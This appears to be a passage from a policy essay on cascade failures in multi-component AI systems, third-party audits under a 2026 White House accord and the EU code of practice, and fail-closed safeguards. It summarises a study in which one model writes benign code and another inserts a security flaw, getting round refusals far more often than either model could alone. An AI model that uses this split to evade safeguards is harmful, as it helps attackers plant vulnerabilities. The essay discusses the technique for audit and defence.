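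In one example, an employee tells their employer's mental health chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. The classification brings in a crisis plan, a language model writes a response to match, and the employer receives a formal report about a passing bad mood. Testing the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because its response was sensible for the crisis described in its input.

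Neumann and Singh support their argument with hypothetical examples and a survey of audit research. They ran no experiment, so their work doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. They propose research on how to trace data through the points where components meet, how to test a system in different configurations, and whether safety filters still work when other components change. They also want the people who run or use the components to take part in audits. They acknowledge that openness carries a risk, because publishing a safety prompt can help someone write an attack against it.

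*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes attempts to produce code with a security flaw using two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but tended to refuse, while Llama 2 70B was less capable. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, so someone who saw only the separate results might have expected about 6% from trying both. When the researchers had Claude write ordinary code and Llama add the flaw, they succeeded 43% of the time. This is strong evidence against adding up separate test results and calling the total safe, but the models are old and the attack was deliberate, so 43% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary combinations go wrong.

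Testing every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical. Five components with four settings each have 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings, which takes 16 well-chosen combinations in this case. That would be a sensible start for a cascade audit, although it could miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once, and five companies would still have to agree to take part.

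### Whether outside audits reach third parties

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether their internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They must hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

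The minimum standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against.

The controls concern the developer's own models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as ways to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and to prevent it from hacking other systems. An auditor could reasonably ask what evidence a developer has about its age-check vendor, but the published commitments do not require auditors to ask.

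Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House lunch but didn't sign the accord, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). This leaves a large gap in auditing Claude on Bedrock, where AWS now stores the traffic and reviews the alerts. Anthropic's auditor can ask Anthropic how well AWS's review works, but Anthropic can't read the traffic, and AWS has made no promise under the accord to give the auditor access. Google signed and also runs a cloud, so its auditor could examine both its AI development and its cloud, if Google agrees to that scope.

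Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would protect careful firms from cheaper, careless ones. Without such rules, a developer could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow scope and still keep its promise. The accord does allow for the steps to become law later.

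The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to consider the software a model is likely to run inside, and to make it easy for the companies that use the model to report serious incidents. A developer could learn from these reports that an outside safeguard had failed, but usually only after the failure.

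The code still gives evaluators no right to examine an identity-check company or a DNA supplier. Amazon and Microsoft signed it, but as developers of their own models, so their promises don't cover how their clouds monitor other developers' models. Both schemes would cover much more if auditors had to list the outside safeguards a developer relies on and report what evidence the developer has for each. Auditors could do this without access to any third party. Having to disclose that its only evidence was a supplier's website would embarrass a developer enough to encourage it to get something better.

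### When a check goes down

Even excellent evidence about a supplier won't keep its service running, so a company also needs a fallback. Failing closed, which means blocking requests while the safeguard is unavailable, is right when an unchecked action could do severe, irreversible harm and the user can wait. A DNA order usually meets both conditions, since nobody can reliably recall a dangerous sequence after it ships, and a day's delay only inconveniences the researcher. The choice is less clear for access to a model that writes attack software, because the request may come from a criminal or from a hospital trying to stop an intrusion within the hour.

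Failing closed mostly harms people the check was never meant to stop. If a companion chatbot locks everyone out when its age checker fails, an adult in distress at 2 a.m. can't talk to it. If it switched everyone to the teenage version instead, that adult would still get a reply.

Some checks can also run late. If AWS's misuse classifiers stopped for three hours, AWS could keep serving established customers, store their traffic and scan it afterwards. It would have more reason to refuse new accounts during those hours, because an attacker could finish and disappear before the scan. An age check has to run first, because a later check can't undo an adult conversation that a child has already had.

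Failing closed also creates a security risk, because attackers can take the whole service offline by attacking one supplier. The supplier may also change the fallback. After another outage in December 2025, Cloudflare said it would rather pass traffic without a bot score than drop it when a configuration file was faulty. That suits most websites, but a chatbot company that relies on bot scores to slow automated attacks would lose that protection during a fault while everything appeared to work.

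The app maker can block the check and log in with a few test accounts to see what its own product does. This takes an afternoon and needs no other company's permission.
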